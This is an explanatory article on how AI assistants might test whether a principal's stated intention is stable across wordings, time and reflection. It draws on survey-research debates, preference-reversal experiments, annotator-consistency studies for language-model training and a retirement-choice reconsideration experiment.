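# Testing Elicited Intentions for Stability Across Framings, Time and Reflection

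## Answers that are formed when the question is asked

Testing an elicited intention for stability means checking whether a person who has said what they want done will give the same answer when the question is worded differently, asked on another day, or asked again after some thought. Survey researchers have put repeated questions to the same people since the 1940s, and a good share of the answers change. This has become a practical matter because AI assistants now book, buy, draft and file things for people, and ask them when a task leaves something open. The assistant then acts on the reply, though quite often the person had no view on the point until asked.

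An assistant's *principal* is the person it acts for and whose instructions it follows. An *elicited intention* is what the principal says they want done when the assistant asks.

Suppose Mara runs a food charity and has a £40,000 bequest to spend. Her assistant asks whether she wants to reach more families or give more to the families the charity already serves. She has never considered the question, but she says "reach more". The assistant could now draft a budget, which Mara can discard if she changes her mind, or sign a three-year lease on larger premises, which will bind the charity even if she does.

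Mara could have arrived at "reach more" in different ways, and the assistant would see the same two words each time. She may have believed for years that a charity should spread its help widely, and would have said so to anyone who asked. Her reply would then be a *settled answer*, one that rests on a view she holds beyond the moment of asking. Or she may have turned a family away that morning, remembered it when she was asked, and answered from that memory. That would be a *constructed answer*, which a person forms when asked, using whatever considerations are in mind at the time. Or she may have no view and have picked the first option to get on with her day, which would make her answer a *non-attitude*.

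### Preferences, intentions and instructions

The assistant's question also doesn't make clear whether it is asking for a preference, an intention or an instruction. A preference is a ranking, such as Mara's ranking of wider reach above deeper support. An intention is a commitment to act, and an instruction is a directive to someone else. Any of these can exist without the others. Mara may rank wider reach higher but intend nothing yet, because her trustees meet in a month. She may also instruct the assistant to budget for wider reach because the trustees have already voted for it, while privately ranking it lower.

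The philosopher Michael Bratman gave the best-known account of what sets intentions apart in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). On his account, a person who intends to do something treats the matter as settled, resists reopening it without a reason, and builds further plans on it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, draw a similar line within a wider scheme for AI, grouping intentions with plans, standards and identities as longer-horizon commitments, separate from passing wants. "Do you want to reach more families?" sounds like a question about a ranking, but the assistant will use the reply as an instruction. Most of the research on unstable answers concerns rankings and opinions, so applying it to intentions needs an argument, which comes after the evidence.

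### Converse's panel and Achen's reply

The modern dispute began in 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse analysed interviews that had asked the same Americans about the same policies in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side two years later, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of the dispute, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 between successive interviews, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to the others and 0 that earlier answers predicted nothing.

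Converse had two reasons for thinking that people's answers had not changed because they had changed their minds. The overall split of opinion barely moved, so a huge number of people would have had to switch in each direction and cancel each other out. And answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart, whereas real changes of opinion should build up over time.

Converse proposed a black-and-white model, in which some people hold a fixed view on an issue and always report it, while everyone else answers at random. Suppose that 20 people in 100 hold a view on a two-sided question and the other 80 guess. At the second interview, about 40 of the guessers will switch sides and about 40 will repeat their first answer by luck. So about 60 people give the same answer twice, but only 20 of them hold the view they repeated. The model implies that the second answer should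 not help predict the third among people who switched between the first two interviews, but should help somewhat among people who repeated themselves, since only some of them were guessing. On one item, about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power, the results matched the model almost perfectly. The other items fitted less well, which Converse attributed to a small group who had really changed their minds. He thought the guessers were hiding their ignorance or obliging the interviewer.

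Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalyzed the same data and attributed the inconsistency to the survey questions rather than the respondents. His model treats each answer as the person's true position plus an error caused by vagueness in the question and the response categories. Once he had estimated this error and corrected for it, nearly all of the inconsistency disappeared.

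It is worth seeing why the panel could not settle this. Under Achen's model the correlation between two interviews is

var(position) / (var(position) + var(error)),

and the years between interviews do not enter, so long as true positions hold still. Under Converse's model, on a two-sided question that divides people evenly, the correlation is simply the share of people who hold a view, and again the years do not enter. A correlation of 0.4 after two years and 0.4 after four therefore fits a public in which 40% of people have opinions. It fits equally well a public in which everyone has an opinion and the questions are bad. The test on people who switched helps less than it seems to, since under Achen's model the people who switch are mostly those near the middle, whose next answer is close to a coin toss anyway. Smith reports that Robert Erikson reanalysed the panel in 1979 and rejected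 a literal reading of the black-and-white model.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If Mara would answer differently tomorrow because "reach more" could mean more households or more neighbourhoods, her assistant should write a clearer question. If she has no view, her answer to a clearer question still won't reflect one.

Smith complained that Converse's concept leaves unclear how empty an answer has to be before it counts as a non-attitude. Converse's descriptions cover people who have no idea what the question refers to, but they also seem to cover people who understand it well, had no earlier feeling about it, and then take a position that reflects their spontaneous opinion. Mara plainly belongs in the second group, and calling her reply a constructed answer distinguishes it from a guess. Smith thought that attitudes and non-attitudes lie on a continuum, and Ghafouri, Choi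 and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a similar spectrum for the human judgements that developers use to train language models.

Experiments that vary whether a question offers "don't know" give better evidence of hidden non-attitudes than the panel correlations do. When the 1978 General Social Survey asked Americans to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, 4.7% said "don't know" when that option wasn't mentioned, and 22.4% when it was. Smith cites other experiments in which offering the option raised the figure by 20 to 25 percentage points. So a sizeable minority will produce an opinion if the question doesn't offer them a way to decline. Similarly, Mara's assistant gave her two options and no way to say that she had not thought about it.

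### Reversals between choosing and pricing

While Converse and Achen were arguing about noise, psychologists were finding stable answers that still contradicted each other. These contradictions were harder to blame on careless respondents or vague wording.

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed participants pairs of bets, one with a high probability of winning a modest amount and the other with a lower probability of winning more. Participants first chose the bet they preferred from each pair and later priced each bet separately. If a person has a ranking and both tasks reveal it, the preferred bet should get the higher price. But people often chose the safer bet and then priced the riskier one higher. The three experiments, with 261 male undergraduates in all, varied whether participants named a buying or a selling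 price, and whether they played the bets for real or earned an hourly wage.

The transcript of one of Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews shows this pattern in a student's answers about two bets. Bet A offered an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points and a 25 in 36 chance of losing 150. Bet B offered a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 and a 1 in 36 chance of losing 100. Their average payoffs were almost identical, at about 385 and 386 points. The student chose B all three times he was asked, but he bid more for A (500, 650 and 550) than for B (400 each time). When Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and his choices, he said "Yeah".

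This student appears to have a settled preference for B however often he is asked to choose, but an equally firm preference for A when he is asked for prices. Random error cannot easily explain this, because errors would fall on both sides. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people naming a price start from the amount to win and adjust downward for the odds and the possible loss, but adjust too little. People making a choice have no such starting point, so the amount to win weighs less. On this account, the task determines which feature of the bet dominates and so produces the ranking.

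The reversals also appeared in studies that addressed the suspicion that students playing for small sums were not trying. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the work with casino patrons in Las Vegas and found reversals for bets that lose money on average as well as for bets that gain it. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott, who were openly sceptical, also found reversals when they ran their own version in 1979 with further controls for weak incentives.

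### Answers as samples of what comes to mind

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, tried to explain both unstable answers and context effects with one theory. Americans who were asked about relations with Russia and about government services in January 1980, and again that June, gave the same answer both times in only 45% to 55% of cases, when about 30% would have done so by chance. One of their examples of context effects was a Cold War experiment in which 37% of respondents would let communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73% among respondents who were first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters, which most people favoured.

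Zaller and Feldman start from what they call the ambivalence axiom, which holds that most people have opposing considerations on most issues. A consideration is any reason for favouring one side over the other. The question brings a sample of these to mind, with too many drawn from whatever the questionnaire or recent events have made prominent, and the person answers from that sample. If the question is asked again later, the sample will differ, so the answer may change. On this view, Converse was wrong that people who waver have no thoughts on the issue, and Achen was wrong that they have a single true position which poorly worded questions fail to record. Zaller and Feldman objected that nobody had explained how to measure whether an attitude is "crystallized" except by its stability, and that "measurement error" was little more than another name for unexplained variance.

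Suppose that seven in ten of the considerations Mara could recall favour wider reach, and that she answers from whichever one comes up first. She will say "reach more" 70% of the time. If she is asked twice, her two answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, even though nothing about her has changed. If she recalls three considerations each time and goes with the majority, the probability falls to about 34%. She leans towards wider reach throughout, but a single answer gives little evidence of how strongly she does.

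The direct evidence for ambivalence comes from an earlier study, *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1987). Interviewers telephoned 457 people in May 1987 and 360 of them again about a month later. They asked policy questions and had people say what came to mind, half of them just before answering and half just after. Among those who spoke before answering, about 40% made remarks on both sides of an issue in a single interview, and about two-thirds did over the two interviews. Asking people to talk may create some ambivalence, a worry Zaller and Feldman raised about similar work by others, but people volunteered these reasons, and most of them bore on the question.

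A recent set of experiments complicates all of these explanations. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) typically asked people to choose between two hypothetical candidates, each described by a list of attributes, then gave them a few similar choices before repeating the first. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% of respondents changed their answer, although only moments had passed and they showed no sign of remembering the first time they were asked. Replacing four flawed questions from a national election survey with improved versions made no significant difference to instability, which counts against Achen. Asking the same leading question before the choice each time, so that the same considerations would be fresh, also made almost no difference, which seems to count against Zaller and Feldman. Jenke and King conclude that much of the noise is inherent in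 human beings. In one of their tests, respondents were told only that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better candidate, and 45% of them still failed to vote for A in one or more of the four contests.

This evidence is arguably too weak to reject the sampling account. A leading question controls one influence on what people recall and leaves the rest to chance, and Jenke and King list averaging over considerations among the processes that could produce the randomness they find. Their standard task also uses invented candidates, about whom nobody could have had a view beforehand, so the 23% is best read as a measure of how noisily people construct an answer when they have to.

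### The case for preferences that people discover

Plott drew a different lesson from the reversals he had failed to get rid of. In *Rational Individual Behaviour in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have stable preferences but have to find out what they are. In the first stage, someone who faces an unfamiliar task with little at stake acts on impulse and chooses inconsistently. In the second, with practice, real incentives and feedback, choices become more systematic and start to reflect what the person wanted all along. In the third, people also learn to anticipate that others are choosing sensibly. On this view, the psychologists had studied people in the first stage and wrongly concluded from their inexperienced choices that they lacked preferences.

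*Is Survey Instability Due to Respondents Who Don't Understand Politics*, an abstract on King's website, makes the related claim that people have stable preferences, which change only for a reason, but give error-prone answers about them. Plott is more hopeful because he expects the errors to shrink with experience.

Repetition alone does not seem to be enough, since the student with the two bets kept his reversal through three rounds. Under Plott's hypothesis, a person must also live with the results and get the chance to do better. That condition is often met for groceries and commuting routes, but it is hard to meet for bequests, leases, surgery and most of the other matters on which a careful assistant would stop to ask, because people face them once or twice in a lifetime. Even if someone's answers settle down after long practice, the settled answers don't show whether the person discovered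 a preference or formed one along the way.

Plott would call Mara's first answer an untutored choice, and Lichtenstein and Slovic would call it constructed. Either way, her assistant doesn't have good reason to sign a lease based on it. They disagree about what should happen next. If Plott is right, she has an answer to find, and experience of the two ways of spending should bring her closer to it. If he is wrong, more experience will add considerations, and her final answer may depend on the order in which she encounters them.

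### From opinions to intentions

In nearly all these studies, people ranked gambles, judged policies or picked candidates. Converse's panel, for example, gave opinions about electric power but didn't commit to doing anything about it. The results bear on what Mara wants done only if a few assumptions hold.

The evidence that people construct answers when asked applies only if the question comes before they have made up their minds. This is common for an assistant, which asks because the principal left something open. If the principal had already decided to expand and had told her trustees, the assistant would be asking her to report a plan, which people can usually do. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) ran a simulated sweater purchase in which all 25 participants needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature before saying what they wanted.

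Her reply must also come from the same sort of process as a survey answer. That seems likely enough when she types two words to choose between two options. It is less likely if she knows that a lease will follow, since a three-year commitment could make her think more carefully than an opinion poll would. The casino results show that reversals persist even when people have experience and money at stake, but they come from bets that were over in a moment rather than commitments lasting years.

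A survey respondent gives an answer and forgets it, but someone who forms an intention begins to plan around it, and if Bratman is right, those plans give them a reason not to reconsider it. An intention could therefore begin as a constructed answer and still remain stable for years. So the finding that people often construct their answers probably applies to intentions too, but the rates of change (23% within minutes, about half in six months) probably do not. Mara would probably be less ready to drop a decision to expand than to change a reply about relations with Russia.

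How much any of this should restrain the assistant depends on whether Mara's answer serves as evidence or as a directive. An answer has *evidential authority* to the extent that it is evidence of what the principal wants. It has *directive authority* to the extent that it permits or requires an action because the principal gave it. Philosophers who write on authority similarly separate an expert's claim to be believed from an official's claim to be obeyed. The experiments bear on evidential authority. Running the charity is Mara's job, so she may be entitled to settle the matter on a whim, and no correlation between interviews can show otherwise.

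Before it acts on "reach more", her assistant has five checks to choose from:

- ask again in other words, using equivalent framings, which are different descriptions of the same options with the same outcomes;
- ask again later;
- show her what each answer would lead to;
- invite her to reflect, for instance through a reconsideration procedure, in which she sees any conflicting answers she has given and keeps or changes them;
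- keep the answer easy to withdraw, so that revocation (taking back an earlier answer so that it no longer guides the assistant) costs her little.

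## How stability is defined and what a repeated answer shows

Three of these checks compare Mara's answers, one across wordings, one over time, and one before and after reflection. She can pass any one of them and fail another.

Suppose the £40,000 would either feed 50 new families or give fuller parcels to the 100 families the charity already serves. Her assistant asks whether she would rather help 50 more families or improve the parcels of 100, and she chooses the 50. Then it asks whether she would rather leave 50 families with nothing or leave 100 with parcels that run out by the weekend. This time she chooses the fuller parcels, because she can't bear to leave the 100 short. The two questions are equivalent framings, so if she gives this pair of replies every month, her answers are stable over time but unstable across framings.

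An answer can also be stable across framings but change over time. Mara might choose the new families in either wording on the day she turned a family away, then choose the fuller parcels in either wording a month later, after visiting a household whose parcel had run out. Or it can be stable across framings and over time but not under reflection. Mara might choose the new families in every wording and every month only because she has forgotten a promise she made to the existing families, and change her answer once she remembers it.

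A change after reflection means something different from a change between wordings or over months. If Mara gives contradictory answers and nothing relevant has happened in between, they can't both report a view she held throughout. Reflection adds something relevant, so her new answer may be a better one.

### Scoring repeated answers

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, and scored each person's stability on a question as

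stability = (times the person chose their more frequent option) / (times the person answered).

Someone who picks the same patient 8 times out of 10 scores 0.8. With two options, the score runs from 0.5 to 1, because one option always accounts for at least half of the answers. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues used the same measure in a larger kidney study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025).

Someone who guesses will score above 0.5 on average. If a person answers by tossing a coin, two askings give the same answer half the time, for a score of 1, and different answers half the time, for a score of 0.5. The average is 0.75. Over ten askings it falls to about 0.62, still above 0.5 because ten tosses split evenly only about a quarter of the time.

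Asking twice also barely distinguishes someone with a real leaning from someone who answers by tossing a coin. If Mara chooses wider reach 70% of the time, her average score over two askings is 0.79, compared with 0.75 for the coin-tosser. Over ten askings the averages would be further apart, at 0.71 and 0.62, but no assistant will ask her that many times.

The score also ignores the order of the answers. A person who chooses A five times and then B five times scores 0.5, and so does a person who alternates between them, although the first pattern looks much more like a change of mind. Even with the full sequence, as Keswani and colleagues point out, it is hard to tell why someone changed, because a record of choices leaves out the reasons for them.

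### How much a match is worth

Mara's assistant is trying to estimate how likely her answer is to be settled, given that she has repeated it. The figures below are invented, but the same arithmetic would apply to real ones.

Suppose that 60% of the answers principals give to questions like this are settled. People with a settled answer repeat it 95% of the time, allowing for an occasional slip, and everyone else repeats theirs 50% of the time. Out of 1,000 principals, 600 have settled answers, and 570 of them repeat those answers. The other 400 have unsettled answers, and 200 of them repeat theirs. Since 570 of the 770 people who repeat their answer are settled, one match raises the probability that an answer is settled from 60% to 74%. A second match raises it to 84%. If Mara's second answer differs from her first, she is one of the 230 people who changed their answer, only 30 of whom had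 a settled one, so the probability drops to 13%.

The assistant therefore learns much more from a mismatch than from a match. This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Let *s* be the probability that a settled person repeats an answer and *u* the probability that an unsettled person does. A match multiplies the odds of a settled answer by *s/u*, which is 1.9 here. A mismatch divides them by (1 − *u*)/(1 − *s*), which is 10. The mismatch has the larger effect whenever

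*u*(1 − *u*) > *s*(1 − *s*),

and on a two-option question this holds as long as settled people repeat themselves more often than unsettled people, and unsettled people do so at least half the time. Behavioural economists have a similar rule for judging people's welfare from their choices, under which a diagnostic test can justify excluding a choice but can't certify one.

A match is stronger evidence of a settled answer when the question has more options. With four options, an unsettled person who picks at random will repeat their answer 25% of the time, so one match raises the probability of a settled answer to 85%. Two matches on a two-option question raise it about as much.

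The 50% figure is probably too low, because people who construct an answer often construct the same one twice. Even with Jenke and King's invented candidates, an average of 77% of respondents repeated their choice. If unsettled principals repeated their answers at that rate, one match would raise the probability only from 60% to 65%.

### Repeats that are not independent

The calculation assumes that Mara forms her second answer afresh. If she remembers the first and repeats it, the assistant has heard one answer twice. Suppose memory makes unsettled people repeat themselves 80% of the time instead of 50%. One match then raises the probability that her answer is settled to only 64%. Even if each match counted as separate evidence, it would take eight of them to pass the 84% that two independent matches give.

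Survey researchers have the same problem when they use repeated questions to estimate how reliable a question is. In an experiment reported in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions* (Schwarz, Revilla and Weber, 2020), respondents saw one of the opening questions again at the end of a survey, on average 127 questions and 20 minutes later. They had to say whether they remembered their earlier answer and then reproduce it. Overall, 60% reproduced it correctly, and Schwarz and colleagues estimated the share who did so from memory at 17%. Recall was no worse after longer gaps within the survey, or among respondents who spent a minute judging whether sentences were grammatical, a task meant to disrupt their memory.

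The 17% estimate comes from a method that *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys* (Rettig and Struminskaya, 2023) also uses. A person can reproduce an earlier answer because they remember it, because their view hasn't changed, or by luck. People who say they don't remember their answer but still reproduce it must be relying on an unchanged view or on luck. Researchers therefore subtract the success rate of people who say they don't remember from that of people who say they do, and attribute the difference to memory.

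This assumes that people who remember their earlier answers are otherwise like people who don't, which is doubtful. Rettig and Struminskaya found that people were more likely to remember an extreme answer, and extreme answers may reflect strong opinions. Mara might remember what she said about the bequest because she cares about it. An assistant that dismissed every answer she remembered would then dismiss some of her most settled ones.

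Waiting before asking again makes people less likely to remember their earlier answers, though the wait may need to be long. Rettig and Struminskaya cite an earlier Dutch study in which about 70% of people reproduced their answers after nine minutes and about 40% after two weeks. In their own German panel, some people still remembered their answers after four months, but few enough that Rettig and Struminskaya considered the risk of distortion low.

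Schwarz and colleagues cite research in which about half of the participants strongly preferred to be consistent, and people with a stronger preference gave more similar answers when they retook a questionnaire. So a high stability score may partly measure how much someone dislikes contradicting themselves.

A conversation with an assistant makes all of this worse, because Mara can scroll up and read what she said. Boerstler and colleagues tried to get independent answers by mixing their repeated questions with dozens of others and shuffling the order of the patients and their features. Mara's assistant has only one question, about one bequest, so she will notice if it asks again.

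If Mara were asked twice in the same afternoon, whatever was on her mind that day, such as the family she had turned away, could affect both answers, even if she had completely forgotten the first. Suppose she would repeat her answer that afternoon 95% of the time, whether or not it was settled. A match would then leave the probability that her answer was settled unchanged at 60%.

### Consistency tests on the ratings that train language models

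Ghafouri and colleagues applied tests like these to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training language models. In this method, annotators rate or compare a model's replies. Developers build a second model to predict those ratings, then train the language model to produce replies that the second model scores highly. Ghafouri and colleagues sort the ratings into four types and argue that developers should find out whether the ratings express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

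| Response type | What lies behind the rating | How to detect it | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the annotator answers because the task demands it | Different scores for the same item on different occasions | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement the annotator forms on the spot from whatever stands out | Different scores for equivalent wordings | Ask better questions and interpret with caution |
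| Measurement artifact | Confusion about the task, or inattention | Scores that make no sense for the content | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator's own values or tastes | Similar scores over time and across wordings | Use it for training |

To test consistency over time, Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. They began with 136 pairs of ratings in which the same person had scored two very similar exchanges at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In 71 of these pairs, the prompts or replies were not identical, so the replies may have deserved different scores. They excluded these and any pairs whose two replies came from different models, leaving 44. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference that was still taking shape. One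 annotator had scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

This annotator probably had no view about the greeting. But all 44 pairs had failed the same test, which was supposed to detect non-attitudes, so the test can't have separated non-attitudes from constructed preferences. The classification relied on judging the content, including whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about it. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could produce identical ratings. They also looked only at inconsistent pairs, so they can't say how often people without a preference repeat an answer by luck or habit, which is a rate the Bayesian calculation depends on.

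In *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues had English-speaking annotators in the United States rate how harmful various prompts were. To test consistency across wordings, Ghafouri and colleagues compared each annotator's scores on three pairs of these prompts that they considered equivalent. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. The widest gap came from an annotator who gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other.

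The result depends on whether the prompts were equivalent, and a single researcher judged that they were. In one pair, the first question was which degrees are most common among senior executives at Goldman Sachs, and the second was where its chief executive went to college. These are different questions, but both are harmless and annotators scored them alike. The reactor prompts are closer in meaning, but one mentions rapidly increasing reactivity and the other maximising power output, and an annotator might reasonably find the first more alarming. That could explain a modest gap, but hardly one of 100 points.

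### Why discarding inconsistent annotators changed the verdicts

When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of the *PluriHarms* prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators also rated harm about 13 points higher on average than the other half.

Ghafouri and colleagues calculated this figure from each annotator's scores on different prompts about the same theme, such as privacy, not from repeated questions. For each annotator and theme, they divided the variation in those scores by the variation they would expect in a random selection of the same person's scores, and counted a low ratio as consistency. By this measure, someone who scores every privacy prompt at 60 is highly consistent, more so than someone who gives a low score to a question about how a school records grades and a high score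 to one about which personal details it keeps. Yet in their analysis of wordings, Ghafouri and colleagues treated the second pattern as correct.

Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated panels of five annotators. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of consistent annotators reached a different majority verdict on 17 prompts, and panels of inconsistent annotators did so on 11. The choice of whom to filter out affects the verdicts, since the annotators that filtering would remove tend to be more permissive. The changes don't show which verdicts were right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better models.

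### Whether genuine preferences are stable

The four types depend on the claim that genuine preferences tend to stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings. Ghafouri and colleagues assume this in their formal framework by setting the probability that someone with a preference gives the same answer under both conditions at about 1. The illustration above used 95%, which is nearly the same assumption.

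The assumption fails for some people with settled views. Mara may have decided, after careful thought, that both uses of the bequest are equally good. If her assistant makes her choose, she may choose differently each time even though her view hasn't changed. In the kidney studies, answers were also less stable when the patients' claims seemed evenly matched, though the effect was milder. An assistant can avoid some of these false alarms by letting her say that either option would do. People also change their minds for good reasons, and a genuine preference can change after years of stability.

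Stability does not guarantee a genuine preference either. The student with the two bets gave the same contradictory rankings every time, and at most one of them could have reflected his real preference. To test the claim properly, researchers would need a sign of genuine preference other than stability. Otherwise "genuine" just means "stable". Zaller and Feldman made a similar complaint about "crystallized" attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues mention a good candidate, whether a person's answers predict their later behaviour, but their experiments did not compare ratings with behaviour.

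They do identify one failure that consistency testing cannot catch, which is that people may understand the same word differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, yet each may score consistently. Both are reporting real preferences, but about different things. Mara may answer "reach more" every month, however the question is worded, because she wants to open in new neighbourhoods, while her assistant thinks she wants to serve more households from a bigger building. Each repeated answer makes it more likely that she has a settled view, but no more likely that the assistant has understood it.

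With many respondents, researchers can look for this statistically by checking whether groups answer the same question differently. That isn't possible with a single principal, but Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest interviewing people about how they interpret the question, which works just as well with one person. Before signing the lease, Mara's assistant could ask her where the new families live.

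## Asking again in different words

The best-known evidence that wording can change an answer comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked students to imagine an outbreak of an unusual disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% preferred the certain programme. Another group chose between the same programmes, described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group preferred the certain programme.

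Saving 200 people out of 600 leaves 400 to die, so the two descriptions are equivalent framings. The *invariance principle* holds that a person's preference between options should be the same under every equivalent framing. Each group saw only one version, so nobody in the experiment contradicted themselves. But the share preferring the certain programme fell by 50 points between the versions, so if the groups were alike, at least 50 people in every 100 would have answered differently had they read the other version.

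In a later article, *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984), Kahneman and Tversky reported that many people were puzzled when they saw that their own answers conflicted. Even after rereading the problem, they still wanted the certain programme when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths, but they also wanted to be consistent. Kahneman and Tversky compared this to an optical illusion, which doesn't go away when someone measures the lines. An assistant that finds a conflict therefore can't assume that pointing it out will resolve it.

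### How the check works

Mara's assistant could run the check in five steps.

1. It writes two equivalent framings of its question. This is harder than it looks. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that many readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, in which case the two versions of the disease problem are not equivalent. It is safer to list everything that each option would lead to, then write both versions from the list.
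2. It separates the two versions so that Mara doesn't simply recall her first answer. It can put other business between them, though a long gap has effects of its own. It should also change the order of the options, in case she tends to pick whichever comes first.
3. It compares her answers. If they differ, the wording may still not be responsible, since Jenke and King's respondents often changed their answers when the wording stayed the same.
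4. It shows her both answers together and asks whether it makes sense to answer the two versions differently.
5. It lets her change either answer, keep both, or say that she doesn't mind which option it takes.

The last two steps are the reconsideration procedure. Without them, the assistant would have to decide which of Mara's answers to believe, so its preferred wording of the question would determine how she spends the bequest.

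### An experiment with retirement choices

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020), Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball tested the procedure on 596 Cornell University students. The students made hypothetical decisions about investing for retirement, with each outcome stated as the amount they would have to live on each year from age 65. At 35, they would choose between a safe investment and a risky one that was equally likely to do well or badly. At 50, they would choose between safe and risky again.

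Benjamin and colleagues presented these decisions in seven formats. One plan, for example, gave an even chance of $150,000 a year and an even chance of a further coin toss between $108,000 and $52,000. Students saw plans like this drawn in two stages, and also as a single draw: a 50% chance of $150,000, a 25% chance of $108,000 and a 25% chance of $52,000. Although the odds are identical, in one comparison between two plans, 25% of students chose one of them when they saw two stages, and 43% chose it when they saw a single draw.

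Each student made 37 choices, with personality and reasoning tests between them in the first session. A computer then displayed each pair of conflicting choices on one screen, and the student judged whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. A student who thought the choices should match could pick either one, or reconsider and keep both or reverse both. The computer also checked for intransitivities, in which a student preferred one plan to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The student could then rank those plans or tick a box to decline.

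The students did all of this twice in one session. Benjamin and colleagues invited 275 of them back two to four weeks later, and 237 returned to do it again, most with different amounts of money.

About half of the pairs that students reviewed were placebos, in which the student's two answers already agreed. Among the 237 students who returned for the second session, students revised conflicting answers to make them agree 46.0% of the time, but changed answers that already agreed only 1.9% of the time. Between the start of the first session and the end of the second, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of those possible to 8.4%, and intransitivities fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. Between the two sessions, however, inconsistencies rose from 11.0% to 15.1%.

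Students also gave reasons for what they did. Combining those reasons with the revision rate gives a rough picture of 100 conflicts:

| What the student did | Reason given | Conflicts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Revised an answer | The first choice was a mistake | 21 |
| Revised an answer | Answering the questions changed what they wanted | 18 |
| Kept both answers | The two situations were different enough | 31 |
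| Either | Some of the options were equally good | 18 |
| Either | Didn't know, was confused, or another reason | 12 |

These figures probably overstate how often students kept conflicting answers, because a conflict they left alone came up again in the next round. Even so, students described only about a fifth of the conflicts as mistakes.

The 18 in the second row are the hardest to interpret. Benjamin and colleagues treat them as having come to understand their preferences better. But these students may have formed their preferences along the way, as with the practised choices in Plott's hypothesis. Researchers have also produced orderly sets of answers by starting people off with an arbitrary number, so more orderly answers are not necessarily more accurate.

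If the students were uncovering preferences they already had, they should have arrived at the same answers in both sessions. Benjamin and colleagues found that the students' initial choices matched across the two sessions 68.1% of the time and their final choices 72.2% of the time, compared with about 49% for random answers. Among students who faced the same amounts of money in both sessions, the figures were 72.5% and 77.7%. The increase from initial to final choices is real but small, given that inconsistencies within the sessions fell by almost two-thirds. Much of the procedure's effect was to make each student's answers consistent with one another within a session.

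One kind of inconsistency did not decline. Students sometimes made one choice for age 50 when they considered it by itself and another when it was part of a complete plan that included the decision at 35. The rate was 13.9% at the beginning and 14.2% at the end. About as many students became more cautious as became bolder. A simple model in which students judge later outcomes against a safe investment they turned down at 35 doesn't explain this, because it predicts that they would take more risks. Nobody has a good explanation, though some of these students may have been expressing something they cared about.

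Benjamin and colleagues also looked for a format whose initial answers would predict what students settled on after reconsidering. They expected the simpler formats to do this, but none of the seven did. So Mara's assistant can't skip the procedure by asking once in the plainest wording and trusting her answer.

### Whether people revise to please the person asking

Someone told that their answers conflict may conclude that they ought to fix them. Psychologists call this a demand effect, and Benjamin and colleagues consider it the main weakness of their method. Their placebo screens show that students didn't change answers merely because they were invited to. But these screens can't show how students respond to hearing that they have contradicted themselves, because the answers on them didn't conflict. A student anxious to seem rational would have kept the answers on the placebo screens and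 corrected the conflicting ones, which is the pattern the experiment found.

Other features of the design do more to address the concern that students revised their answers to please the experimenters. Students could always keep both answers, and the computer asked whether they wanted to without recommending either choice. Benjamin and colleagues also broke a complicated principle of decision theory into small steps, so that students could judge each one without an explanation that might sound like advice. When students gave their reasons, they said they had chosen what the experimenters wanted in 0.6% of revisions and 2.6% of cases where they kept conflicting answers, though people may not admit or notice doing this. The inconsistency that never declined is better evidence, because students revising to please the experimenters should have revised that one too.

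In hindsight, Benjamin and colleagues found fault with their own wording. The screen told students that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other option in another, and the researchers recommend "and" instead. Matching options also had the same letter across formats, which may have hinted that the answers should match. The researchers propose letting students change a revised answer back. An assistant could easily offer Mara the same chance, and if she returned to her earlier answer as readily as she had left it, neither answer would deserve much weight.

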